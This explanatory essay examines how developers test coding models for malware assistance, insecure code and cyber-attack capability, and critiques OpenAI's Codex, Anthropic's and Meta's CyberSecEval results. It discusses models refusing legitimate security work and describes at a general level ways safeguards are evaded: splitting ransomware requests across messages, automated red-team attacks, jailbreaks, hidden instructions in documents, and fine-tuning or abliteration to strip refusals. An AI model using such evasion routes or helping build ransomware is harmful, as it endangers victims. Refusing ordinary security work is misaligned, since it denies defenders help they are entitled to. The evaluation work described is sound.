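# Building coding models and testing them for malicious code and cyber misuse in the same organisation

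## Coding models, cyber misuse and the tests that link them

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, or leaves a file half finished, and the model supplies the code. A coding agent works through a programming task by itself. It edits files, runs commands, reads error messages and tries again until the program works or time runs out. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples.

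Much of what makes a coding model useful to a programmer would also be useful to someone who breaks into computers. For example, finding the flaw that crashes a web server is the first step towards either repairing the server or attacking it. Companies that sell coding models therefore test them for misuse and build protections against it, so the same organisation builds the model, designs the tests and judges the results. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the leading AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that internal testers have the advantage of knowing how the model works but may have blind spots that come from their organisation's biases.

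### One program, two uses

A short program can encrypt every file in a folder so that nobody can read the contents without a secret key. The same code can serve as a backup tool for someone who runs it on her own laptop before copying the folder to a storage service, or as ransomware for an intruder who runs it on a hospital's server, keeps the key and demands money for it. The two uses differ only in their purpose and in whether the owner of the files agreed.

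*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of security tests from Meta, gives the example of a script that encrypts a home directory and concludes that code alone is neither malicious nor benign. Security specialists call such code, and the knowledge behind it, dual use because it serves both defenders and attackers. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely harming defensive work. A developer could make sure that its model never helps with ransomware by having it decline anything to do with encryption, but it would then lose users who need encryption for legitimate tasks such as backing up a laptop.

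So a developer has to consider who is asking and whose files are at stake, as well as the code itself. OpenAI has argued that cyber risk depends on the user as well as on the model. But the developer often can't tell who the user is, and then it has to estimate what share of the people making a given request are likely to be attackers. Anthropic lets anyone use its model Claude Opus 5 to search source code (the form in which programmers write software) for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that weaken its security. It blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which software usually reaches customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, explains that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers tend not to. Anthropic accepts that the block also stops some people who search binaries for innocent reasons.

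### Three harms

People who worry about coding models and security may be worrying about any of three different things.

One is malicious code, meaning software written to harm or intrude, which the model produces because a user asked for it. Here the model writes the folder program for a user who plans to extort the hospital with it.

Insecure code is a separate problem because it can come from a harmless request. For example, a user asks for a backup tool, and the model writes one that leaves the secret key in a readable file beside the encrypted folder, so any thief can open the backup. The model had no reason to refuse, so the remedy is better training and tools that scan code for known weaknesses. Bhatt and colleagues found insecure suggestions from every model they studied.

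An agent can also carry out an attack itself. For example, it could break into a hospital's network, find the folders that matter, encrypt them and delete the backups. The user may never ask for malware, since many of the steps are commands that system administrators type every day. An agent with network access could also cause harm without a malicious user. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' policies distinguish deliberate misuse from hazards that arise unintentionally from a model's cyber skills.

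### Refusal tests

To test whether a model will help with cyber misuse, a developer collects requests, sends them to the model and grades the answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes mixing prompts the model should decline with ones it should answer cautiously and ones it should simply answer. The refusal rate is the share of disallowed requests that the model declines. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the model declines or a safeguard blocks.

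A model's refusal rate on malicious requests means very little without its refusal rate on honest ones. Suppose a test contains 100 requests for malicious code, such as ransomware, and 100 for honest tools, such as a backup program. A model that declines all 200 has a refusal rate of 100% on the malicious requests, but nobody could sell it because it also turns away every honest customer. A model that declines 95 of the malicious requests and 2 of the honest ones has a lower rate, 95%, but a company could sell it.

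Real models show a milder version of the same trade-off. In Anthropic's cyber-related tests of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off is not inevitable, though. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without the standing instructions the company adds in its own chat product, the model gave harmless responses, which include safe redirections as well as refusals, to 96.34% of harmful requests and declined only 0.09% of benign ones. Those prompts cover 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and violent extremism, so the figures describe the model's general conduct rather than its handling of cyber requests specifically.

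A refusal test covers only the requests on its list, in the testers' wording. Someone who wants ransomware can ask for the encrypting program in one message, a way to send a key to another computer in the next, and a polite letter requesting payment in a third. Bhatt and colleagues warned that a model may comply when a user hides a harmful aim among harmless-looking requests, but their own tests used only single requests.

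### Capability tests

If the model does agree, whether it could do real damage depends on whether the encryption works and, much more, on whether the model can get the program onto the hospital's server. Capability tests measure this skill. Developers generally run them with the protections switched off, because a model that declines a task scores zero however skilled it is.

The Frontier Model Forum lists several test designs. In one, the model has to write code for a specific malicious purpose, such as encrypting files. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is an emulated network in which the model attempts a complete multi-step attack. Controlled trials compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine.

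Anthropic gave Opus 5 a collection of known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox web browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. The model succeeded in 131 of 250 trials, in a test setting that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an earlier version of the model, which completed an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. The Institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them.

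That conclusion is rightly narrower than the raw score would suggest. The task was easier than a real attack because the model started inside the network with an objective already set, and nobody was defending the network. The Frontier Model Forum points out that published solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Test results can also understate a model's ability, and the Institute thought that a larger computing budget would probably have improved the results.

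A developer's response to such scores depends on its capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two thresholds are common across the industry. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and the other if it carries out a complete attack with no human involved. OpenAI describes its "High" level as the ability either to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

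These definitions leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" help, and that a single test will rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. One response is to take precautions before a model has clearly reached one. After scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI says it took a similar approach in biology, strengthening safeguards and expanding testing as its models approached the threshold.

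### Safeguard tests

Many of a model's protections sit outside the model itself. One is the classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers so that the developer can block, reroute or review the risky ones. Opus 5 has two such layers. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

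Two numbers describe how well a classifier sorts. Recall is the share of risky cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Say that 10,000 requests arrive in a day and 100 of them are risky. A classifier flags 270 requests, of which 90 are risky. Its recall is 90%, since it caught 90 of the 100. Its precision is only 33%, because 180 of its 270 flags fell on honest users. And yet those 180 make up less than 2% of the 9,900 honest requests. When risky requests are rare, a classifier can leave nearly every honest user alone and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. (One that flags everything has a recall of 100% and, here, a precision of 1%. This is the model that refuses everything, over again.)

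Precision and recall also apply to the automatic graders that score many of these tests. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 model responses by hand and found that their grader had 94% precision and 84% recall in spotting answers that would help an attacker. If those rates held across the whole test, the true number of helpful answers was about 12% higher than the grader's count.

Recall on a fixed set of examples is a poor measure of how well safeguards work against an attacker who rewords a request each time it fails. Developers therefore also pay or invite people to try to break the safeguards before others do, a practice called red teaming. Red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent.

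Anthropic has automated part of this work, and the folder program turns up again in the result. An attacking model, with no safeguards of its own, gets up to 400 calls to the protected model. It learns when a call has failed, and it can go back to an earlier point and try another route. One of its tasks is to encrypt a victim's directory, lock the key so that only the attacker can recover it, and contact the attacker's server. An automatic check then confirms whether all this really happened. (Even here an innocent twin exists: a company's backup service may well keep the keys centrally and report to a server.)

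Anthropic reports a very low success rate against Opus 5. Of the outside firms it hired, Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours, using prompting it did not expect to carry over to other tasks, and 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. This is decent evidence that the model can resist a casual attacker, but little evidence that it could resist a criminal group with a few months to try.

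### Why one score cannot stand in for another

Two of Anthropic's models have similar refusal figures but differ widely in their ability to exploit a browser, a difference that those figures alone would not reveal. On the harmful requests described above, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 97.46% for Opus 4.8 and 96.34% for Opus 5. On the Firefox task, Opus 4.8 produced 22 working exploits in 250 trials and Opus 5 produced 131, about six times as many.

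A weak model might never refuse a request for ransomware, yet do no damage because the programs it writes crash. Lack of skill can also pass for good behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues counted an answer as helpful to an attacker only if it contributed significantly to the task, so a model could do well on their test through incompetence.

A good result on a safeguard test applies to a model only when it runs with those safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers. The model's training to refuse remains, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples can undo it while leaving the underlying skill intact. A safeguard that resists attack can also produce false refusals, because a classifier that no attacker can get past may block legitimate code too, including every backup tool.

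### The people involved

Several groups within a developer share this work, though companies divide it differently and differ over who has the final say. Model trainers use examples and feedback to teach the model what to decline. Product engineers build the tool around the model, including the permissions that limit what an agent can touch. Policy staff write the acceptable-use rules that define which requests are disallowed, and a refusal rate is meaningless without that definition. Security researchers design the attack tasks and try to defeat the protections; at Anthropic, some of them belong to a Safeguards Research Team that works alongside the larger group responsible for running the safeguards. Abuse investigators start work once the model has users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that they detect suspicious activity, work out what the person was doing and, where the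 evidence allows, who it was, then ban the accounts and improve the defences. The people who approve a release combine the findings, which sometimes change the product. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that tests of a tool for operating a computer showed it could help spammers, and that before the launch the company added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

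## OpenAI's malware tests for Codex, 2021 to 2025

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex and described the harm it might do. OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT language models on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Given a short description of a function, the largest version wrote a correct one at the first attempt for 28.8% of 164 test problems. A related version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type.

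All the authors did the work at OpenAI, so the paper is an early example of a developer examining its own coding model for misuse. The security findings describe a model far weaker than the coding agents on sale today, so they are not evidence about current products.

### What the 2021 model could do for an attacker

Chen and colleagues found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could supply parts of them. It did poorly at writing injection payloads, text that makes a database or command line run an attacker's instructions. But it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory and its subfolders, which is the core of both backup tools and ransomware.

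The researchers also tested Codex at finding vulnerabilities and compared it with static analysis tools, which scan source code for known patterns of error without running it. Codex did worse than even rudimentary tools, and the team found no case where it gave better or faster results. Static analysis tools tend to miss flaws that depend on what a program is for, such as a missing check on who may approve a payment. Chen and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually excel at finding those flaws.

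A third group of experiments concerned software dependencies, the packages of other people's code that most programs rely on. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a name one typo away from a popular one, a trick called typosquatting. Codex seldom suggested vulnerable or malicious packages overall. But when the researchers typed the start of the misspelled name of a package that the main Python library had already removed, Codex completed it, so a programmer who made the same typo would have got no warning.

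Codex also wrote insecure code. The team collected about 30,000 samples in which Codex set up encryption, and counted a sample as clearly insecure if it used too short a key or an encryption mode that experts advise against. Codex models of every size often failed this easy check, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". They based this partly on the model's general limits, which matter because useful malware has many parts that must work together. When they combined simple operations in one request, the success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. At that rate, four extra operations would cut the success rate to between 1/16 and 1/81 of its original value. The team also consulted professional threat analysts and watched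 online forums, where they saw enthusiasm for coding models but no mention of using them to write malware.

The conclusion about the barrier to entry was probably right for a model this weak, but the evidence for it is more limited than it looks. The experiments tested the model alone, not whether it helped novices build malware. The paper also describes its results on malicious code and vulnerability discovery only in words, without prompt counts or success rates, so a later team could not repeat the tests on a newer model and measure the change.

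For a model offered as an online service, Chen and colleagues proposed reviewing users, restricting permitted uses, monitoring activity and limiting request rates. They warned that monitoring and rate limits might become less effective as models improved. Against insecure code, they suggested documentation, human review and output filters. All of these measures are external to the model, and none of the experiments tested whether Codex would refuse a malicious request.

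In 2021, OpenAI's coding models were worse at finding vulnerabilities than rudimentary scanners, but they later improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The model failed when he only asked it to find the flaw. He then guided it through setting up a test environment and feeding the software malformed inputs, and within a week this uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities.

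### Training codex-1 to refuse malware

In May 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a coding agent that runs on the company's own servers. The agent used codex-1, a version of the general-purpose model o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists malicious software among the product's main risks and describes training the model to decline requests for it, a protection that the 2021 paper had not proposed.

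OpenAI already had rules and training examples that taught its models to refuse harmful requests in ChatGPT, such as requests for instructions on making illegal drugs. These carried over to related coding tasks, so the model would also refuse to build a website for selling the drugs. For malware, OpenAI began by writing a more detailed policy, and it also created new training data. The addendum does not include the policy, so outside readers cannot tell exactly which requests the model was supposed to refuse.

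OpenAI generated artificial training examples in bulk, using what it calls a synthetic data pipeline. Each example could combine a prompt, snippets of code and the configuration of an environment, meaning the files, software and settings an agent starts with. OpenAI does not explain why it included environments, but an agent's task is often impossible to judge without them. For example, a request to make a program skip files it has already encrypted is routine maintenance if the program is a backup tool, but helps an extortionist if the same folder contains a ransom note.

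OpenAI then trained codex-1 to refuse certain high-risk requests outright and to answer others with only background or defensive information. For example, the model might explain how to detect a program that steals passwords without writing one. OpenAI also trained it to handle dual-use work "without excessive refusal or hedging". The training included borderline cases and adversarial examples so that the model would follow the policy in unclear situations.

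The concern about excessive refusal was for programmers whose legitimate work may involve the same techniques as malware. OpenAI gives low-level kernel engineering as an example. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware and what every other program may do. An antivirus product may install code in the kernel to monitor each file as it opens, and some malware does so to hide its own files.

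In OpenAI's tests, codex-1 had a refusal rate of 0.97 on a large synthetic benchmark of malware-related tasks and 0.98 on a "golden set" of cases that the company's policy experts had written or chosen.

The synthetic score is hard to interpret. OpenAI says the benchmark includes ambiguous and dual-use prompts, but it scores the model by refusal rate and treats higher as better. Under the policy, the model should help with some dual-use work, so if the benchmark includes such requests, a model could raise its score by refusing people it should have helped. If OpenAI counted only the prompts its policy forbids, the score makes sense but leaves out the cases the company was worried about. The addendum does not specify which prompts were counted, or whether the test prompts were separate from the training examples. If they overlapped, the model could have scored well without learning the general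 rule.

### Monitors and the sandbox

In addition to relying on refusals, OpenAI added two monitors to its existing programme for detecting abuse. One looks for attempts to get forbidden malware-related content. The other checks whether a task breaks any of the company's policies, and would catch a request for the drug-selling website. Both use a language model prompted with written instructions on what to look for, which labels each request accordingly. OpenAI did not publish recall or precision for either monitor.

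The agent also worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. During setup, the sandbox had internet access so that it could copy in the user's code and install the packages the code needed. Internet access was then off while codex-1 was in control, so the agent could not flood a website with traffic or break into a remote computer, even if the user asked it to. It could not reach files on the user's own machine either.

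This protection works even when the model fails to recognise a malicious request, but it only covers attacks that the agent would carry out itself. A user who persuaded codex-1 to write ransomware could export the code and run it elsewhere.

The sandbox soon became more flexible. With GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, users could run the agent on their own computers as well as on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) explains that the local agent ran in a sandbox by default, but users could approve running a command outside it if the command had failed inside. On OpenAI's servers, users could now choose which websites the agent could visit for each project, or give it full internet access. Users had told the company that they understood the risks and wanted the choice. An agent might discover mid-task, for instance, that it needed a package the user had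 forgotten to install.

The change made the agent more useful, but it also altered whom the sandbox protects. The closed default still protects honest users by limiting the damage if the agent makes a mistake or obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page, but a malicious user can open the sandbox. In May OpenAI had listed the missing network connection among its safeguards against users with harmful aims. In September it described the closed network as a way to reduce the risk of hidden instructions, theft of the user's data and accidental connections to malicious sites. Stopping malicious users now depended more on the model's refusals and on monitoring.

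### Four models, two different tests

OpenAI published malware or cyber-misuse results for four Codex models between May and December 2025. It rated all four below its "High" level of cyber capability. It first applied that level, as a precaution, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Model | Date (2025) | Synthetic malware test, refusal rate | Golden set, refusal rate | Policy compliance on cyber requests (real traffic / synthetic) | False-refusal rate for security work |
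|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | May | 0.97 | 0.98 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5-Codex | September | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December | Not reported | Not reported | 0.921 / 0.939 | Described in words only |

With GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the synthetic benchmark and reported only those on the golden set, where the model refused every request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says the company reused its codex-1 approach, and reports another perfect score.

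Once two models in a row have scored 1, the golden set cannot show whether the later one is better. It can only show whether a model has become worse, which is still a useful check before a release. Even the rise from 0.98 to 1 may mean very little, because OpenAI does not say how many cases the set contains. If the set had 50 cases, codex-1 failed one, and that case accounts for the whole improvement. OpenAI has used small sets in other tests. For example, o4-mini's score of 0.93 in one category of extremist content came from correct refusals on 28 of 30 prompts (OpenAI, 2025).

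The size of the set also limits what a perfect score can prove. If a model wrongly helps with a share *p* of malicious requests, its chance of getting through 50 of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^50, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.058. A perfect score on 50 cases is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 cases. Both figures assume that the cases are a fair sample of what attackers ask for, which a list drawn up by policy experts is unlikely to be.

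OpenAI had already run into this problem with its tests for other kinds of forbidden content. It described the older tests as "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for further progress to show, and it built harder ones around cases that its models had handled badly. OpenAI reported that o3 avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time on the older test for threatening harassment, but only 66.6% of the time in the same category on the harder test. The harder prompts do not represent ordinary use, but the gap shows that a score near 1 can depend heavily on easy questions. As of November, OpenAI had still not published malware results from a harder counterpart to the golden set.

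For the December release, GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports a policy compliance rate instead of a golden-set score. The test covers a wider range of cyber requests, including malware creation, password theft and attacks that chain several exploits together. OpenAI drew some of the requests from real traffic and generated others, and it says that none overlapped with the training data.

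This test separates models much better. On requests from real traffic, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.900 for GPT-5 Thinking, 0.866 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.966 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2-Codex, the version of GPT-5.2 built for programming, scored 0.921. OpenAI calls this slightly below GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is fair as a comparison of scores, but the coding model failed more than twice as often. It broke the policy on cyber misuse in 7.9% of cases, against 3.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and on synthetic requests in 6.1%, against 0.7%.

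The scores of 1 and 0.92 in the table are not comparable, because the requests and the scoring both changed. It is also impossible to tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex was safer than the previous Codex model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has no published score on the new test. OpenAI compared GPT-5.2-Codex with two general-purpose models instead.

### How much legitimate work did the models refuse?

None of the four cards gives a false-refusal rate for programming or security work in its section on malware or cyber misuse. That rate would show whether OpenAI had avoided the problem it raised about kernel engineers. OpenAI repeated the concern in the same words for codex-1, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and each time published only the rate at which the model refused.

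OpenAI had already tested whether its models refused harmless requests. Its tests of o3-mini, an earlier model, included harmless questions that sound violent, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. OpenAI also reported that o3, the model from which it made codex-1, complied with 84% of benign prompts on sensitive topics. Most of those prompts had nothing to do with code, so the figure cannot show how the model handles benign coding requests. A month later, OpenAI compared codex-1 with o3 on its standard refusal test and listed the scores for harmful content but omitted the one for benign prompts.

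Safety figures can mislead when they are reported without the rate of compliance with benign requests. For example, OpenAI tested how often its models would wrongly decline to call an image generator, using prompts that people had selected to be difficult. With GPT-4o making the decision, the system avoided unsafe results 96% of the time and complied with 86% of benign requests. With o3, it avoided unsafe results 98% of the time but complied with only 55% of benign requests. Judged on the safety figures alone, o3 would have looked like a small improvement.

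The Codex cards come closest to reporting a false-refusal rate in a sentence about GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI observed "minimal regression in helpfulness on benign cyber requests" and a small drop on high-risk dual-use ones. This at least reports the loss where readers would look for it, and it suggests that defenders doing sensitive work lost more than ordinary programmers did. Without numbers, though, the size of the "small" drop is unclear, and a comparison with the previous model doesn't show how often that model already refused. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI used almost the same sentence but wrote of "concreteness" instead of helpfulness. A model can become less concrete without refusing anything, by answering in generalities that an engineer cannot use, and a false-refusal rate would not measure that.

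When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI acknowledged that security teams could run into restrictions when they imitated attackers, analysed malware to repair the damage, or stress-tested critical infrastructure. Its remedy was an invitation-only pilot of trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users cyber capabilities withheld from the general public. The pilot was open to professionals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities responsibly and to organisations with a clear professional need. OpenAI did not say how often its models had blocked such teams' work.

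## Meta's CyberSecEval and coding models that anyone can download

OpenAI published Codex's scores on its malware tests but not the test requests, so nobody outside the company can run the same tests on another model. In December 2023 a team at Meta released CyberSecEval, a free set of security tests for models that write code, and Bhatt and colleagues reported how seven models performed on it. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's general-purpose Llama 2 family, and Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on programming.

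Anyone could download Meta's models and run them on their own machines, so Meta could not rely on monitoring and account bans as OpenAI did. The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because they come from models far weaker than those on sale today, but later testers still face the problems Meta's team ran into.

### Testing for insecure code

One half of CyberSecEval measures how often a model writes insecure code when given harmless programming tasks. To find tasks in which a mistake was likely, Bhatt and colleagues built a static analysis tool, the Insecure Code Detector, with 189 rules covering 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. They ran it over a large collection of open-source code and kept the places where it found a match. For example, many C programs copy text with the function strcpy, which does not check whether the text fits into the memory available for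 it.

Each match became a test. In the autocomplete version, the model is given the ten lines before the weakness and continues the code. In the instruction version, another language model turns the surrounding code into a request in plain English, and the model under test writes the code from scratch. The model passes if the detector finds no weakness in its answer.

On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary programming, because every test starts from a place where a human programmer had written insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues checked 50 answers per language by hand and found that the detector had 96% precision but only 79% recall. If those rates held across the whole test, the true share of insecure answers was about 36%.

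The paper's most quoted finding is that models with more coding skill wrote more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues speculated that a model which is better at learning patterns from its training data also learns more of the bad habits in it. This is plausible, but at least part of the correlation may come from how they measured coding skill. They scored each answer by how closely it resembled the original human code, which contained a weakness in every test. A model that copied the insecure line therefore did worse on security but scored higher on skill than if it had written a safe line. The correlation also does not fit well with the result for CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which Bhatt and colleagues call the most capable coding model they tested. It failed 25% of the tests, fewer than the average.

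The third edition of the tests, which Meta published in July 2024 with its Llama 3 models, provides some better evidence. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) found that larger Llama 3 models wrote insecure code more often than smaller ones. This comparison does not depend on resemblance to the original. The largest model, Llama 3 405B, failed 30.55% of the autocomplete tests and 38.57% of the instruction tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed slightly fewer, at 29.84% and 35.24%.

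More recent results show no simple link between a model's price and the security of its code. In November 2026 Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells training in secure programming, reported between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code across more than 30 models. On its risk scale, where lower is better, the budget model GPT 6 Luna scored 19.4 and the much more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.6. It also found that a vague instruction to write secure code did little to reduce the measured risk, while detailed rules cut it by up to 70%. The company sells such rules, so that finding needs independent confirmation.

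### Testing for help with attacks

The other half of CyberSecEval tests whether a model will help an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues took their list of attack methods from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to describe what intruders do, from scouting a network to hiding on a machine. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, and a program combined them into requests. Meta's Llama-70b-chat then reworded the requests to make them more varied. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack.

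Each model answered each prompt three times. A program first checked each answer for typical refusal wording. If it found none, Llama-70b-chat described what the answer could mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b decided whether the answer would help an attacker.

The models complied with about half of the requests (53% in the paper's summary, 52% in its main text). Code Llama models complied more often than Llama 2 models. The paper offers two explanations, that Code Llama was better able to do what the prompts asked and that it may have received less safety training. The test cannot separate these explanations because only useful answers count as compliance.

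The paper is confusing about which requests the models refused. It says the models were more helpful with ambiguous requests, such as finding other machines on a network, than with requests to hide from defenders, but one of its summary points says the opposite. It also says the Llama and Code Llama models declined on average more than 61% of requests in every category, which is hard to reconcile with an overall compliance rate of about half.

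A bigger problem is that a defender could honestly send some of the prompts. Bhatt and colleagues set out to test openly malicious requests, but the prompt fragments include openings such as "As a security analyst" and requests for a "benign example". A model that answered such a request might have done the right thing, but the test would still have counted the answer against it.

The second edition, in 2024, partly addressed this by measuring false refusals, in which a model declines a borderline request that it ought to answer. It also added small exploit puzzles, which a program generated afresh so that models could not have memorised the solutions. The puzzles still understated what models could do. Wan and colleagues note that researchers at Google got results up to 20 times better by giving models tools and letting them work in several steps.

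### Did Llama 3 help people break into computers?

For the third edition, Wan and colleagues ran a trial with Meta employees. Of the 141 who volunteered, 62 completed it. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

Each participant had an hour to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then another hour to break into a different one using a search engine and Llama 3 405B without moderation. Both machines came from the easy level of Hack The Box, a service for practising hacking, and the researchers randomised which one came first. They counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the network, identifying a possible vulnerability, exploiting it and taking full control.

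With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases on either machine. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

That is a fair reading, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants' results varied so much that only a large effect could have been detected clearly, and a 22% gain is not trivial. Everyone also used the model second, after an hour of practice, which may have made it look more helpful than it was. On the other hand, some participants may have been short of time in the second hour because they had meetings. If half the participants had used the model first, the researchers could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

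The team also had Llama 3 attack a Windows server by itself. In 85 runs, it found open services and sometimes identified vulnerabilities, but never got an exploit to work. The researchers did not try more advanced prompting or extra tools, and they acknowledged that a skilled attacker might do better.

### The filters that came with Llama 3

Meta released three filters for anyone building products with Llama 3. One of them, Llama Guard 3, is a classifier that flags requests and answers that could help an attacker. When it checked both, Llama 3 405B complied with attack requests 50.4% less often, but the filter also blocked 10% of borderline requests that it should have allowed. When it checked only the answers, it blocked 2% of those requests. A company whose customers include many security engineers might reasonably choose the weaker, answers-only setting.

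Code Shield scans the code a model writes, usually in less than a tenth of a second, and blocks any that looks insecure. It relies on the Insecure Code Detector, which also scores the CyberSecEval tests, so a model with Code Shield switched on should pass nearly all of them. But the detector's recall is 79%, so about one in five insecure answers would still reach the programmer.

The third filter, Prompt Guard, looks for jailbreaks and for hostile instructions hidden in documents. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in one test and 71.4% of hidden instructions in another. The missed hidden instructions are more worrying for a coding agent, because it reads many files and web pages that its user did not write.

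### What changes when people can download the model

These filters protect a product only if the company running the model uses them. A firm that offers Llama 3 as an online service has good reasons to run Llama Guard, but a criminal with his own copy of the model has no reason to. Wan and colleagues therefore addressed much of their advice on misuse to the companies that host the model.

The developer of a closed model can see how people use it. If somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer can fix it for every user at once, and it can close the account of a person who keeps asking for ransomware. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either when people run copies on their own machines. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

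A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user can undo it with further training. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also mentions abliteration, another way to remove a model's tendency to refuse. Once the model is public, the developer can therefore supply only refusal training and optional filters. It has the most control earlier, when it chooses what to train the model on and whether to release the weights.

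Wan and colleagues judged the risks of Llama 3 to be comparable to those of other leading models, both open and closed. This is a common argument for releasing weights, and it has some force, because an attacker gains little from a new model if he can already get an equally good one. But a closed model of equal skill is less useful to him, because its developer can monitor his use and cut him off. Comparisons with other open models can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If each developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, every release will be judged comparable, but the total increase after ten releases may be large.

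### What the makers of open-weight models disclose

The leading open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from China. The Beijing company Z.ai released one of them, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. According to CAISI, Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but reported no results for cyber skills or safeguards.

CAISI ran those tests itself. It sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which an agent has to build an exploit for a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Building exploits is a normal part of security research, so Z.ai may have intended this. But an attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose may not need a jailbreak.

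CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as skilled as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones in the full set of exploit-building tasks, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for this comparison, so the public versions might have achieved less.

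Several Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had weaker offensive skills and stronger defensive ones. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it made GLM-5.3 available for download in August.

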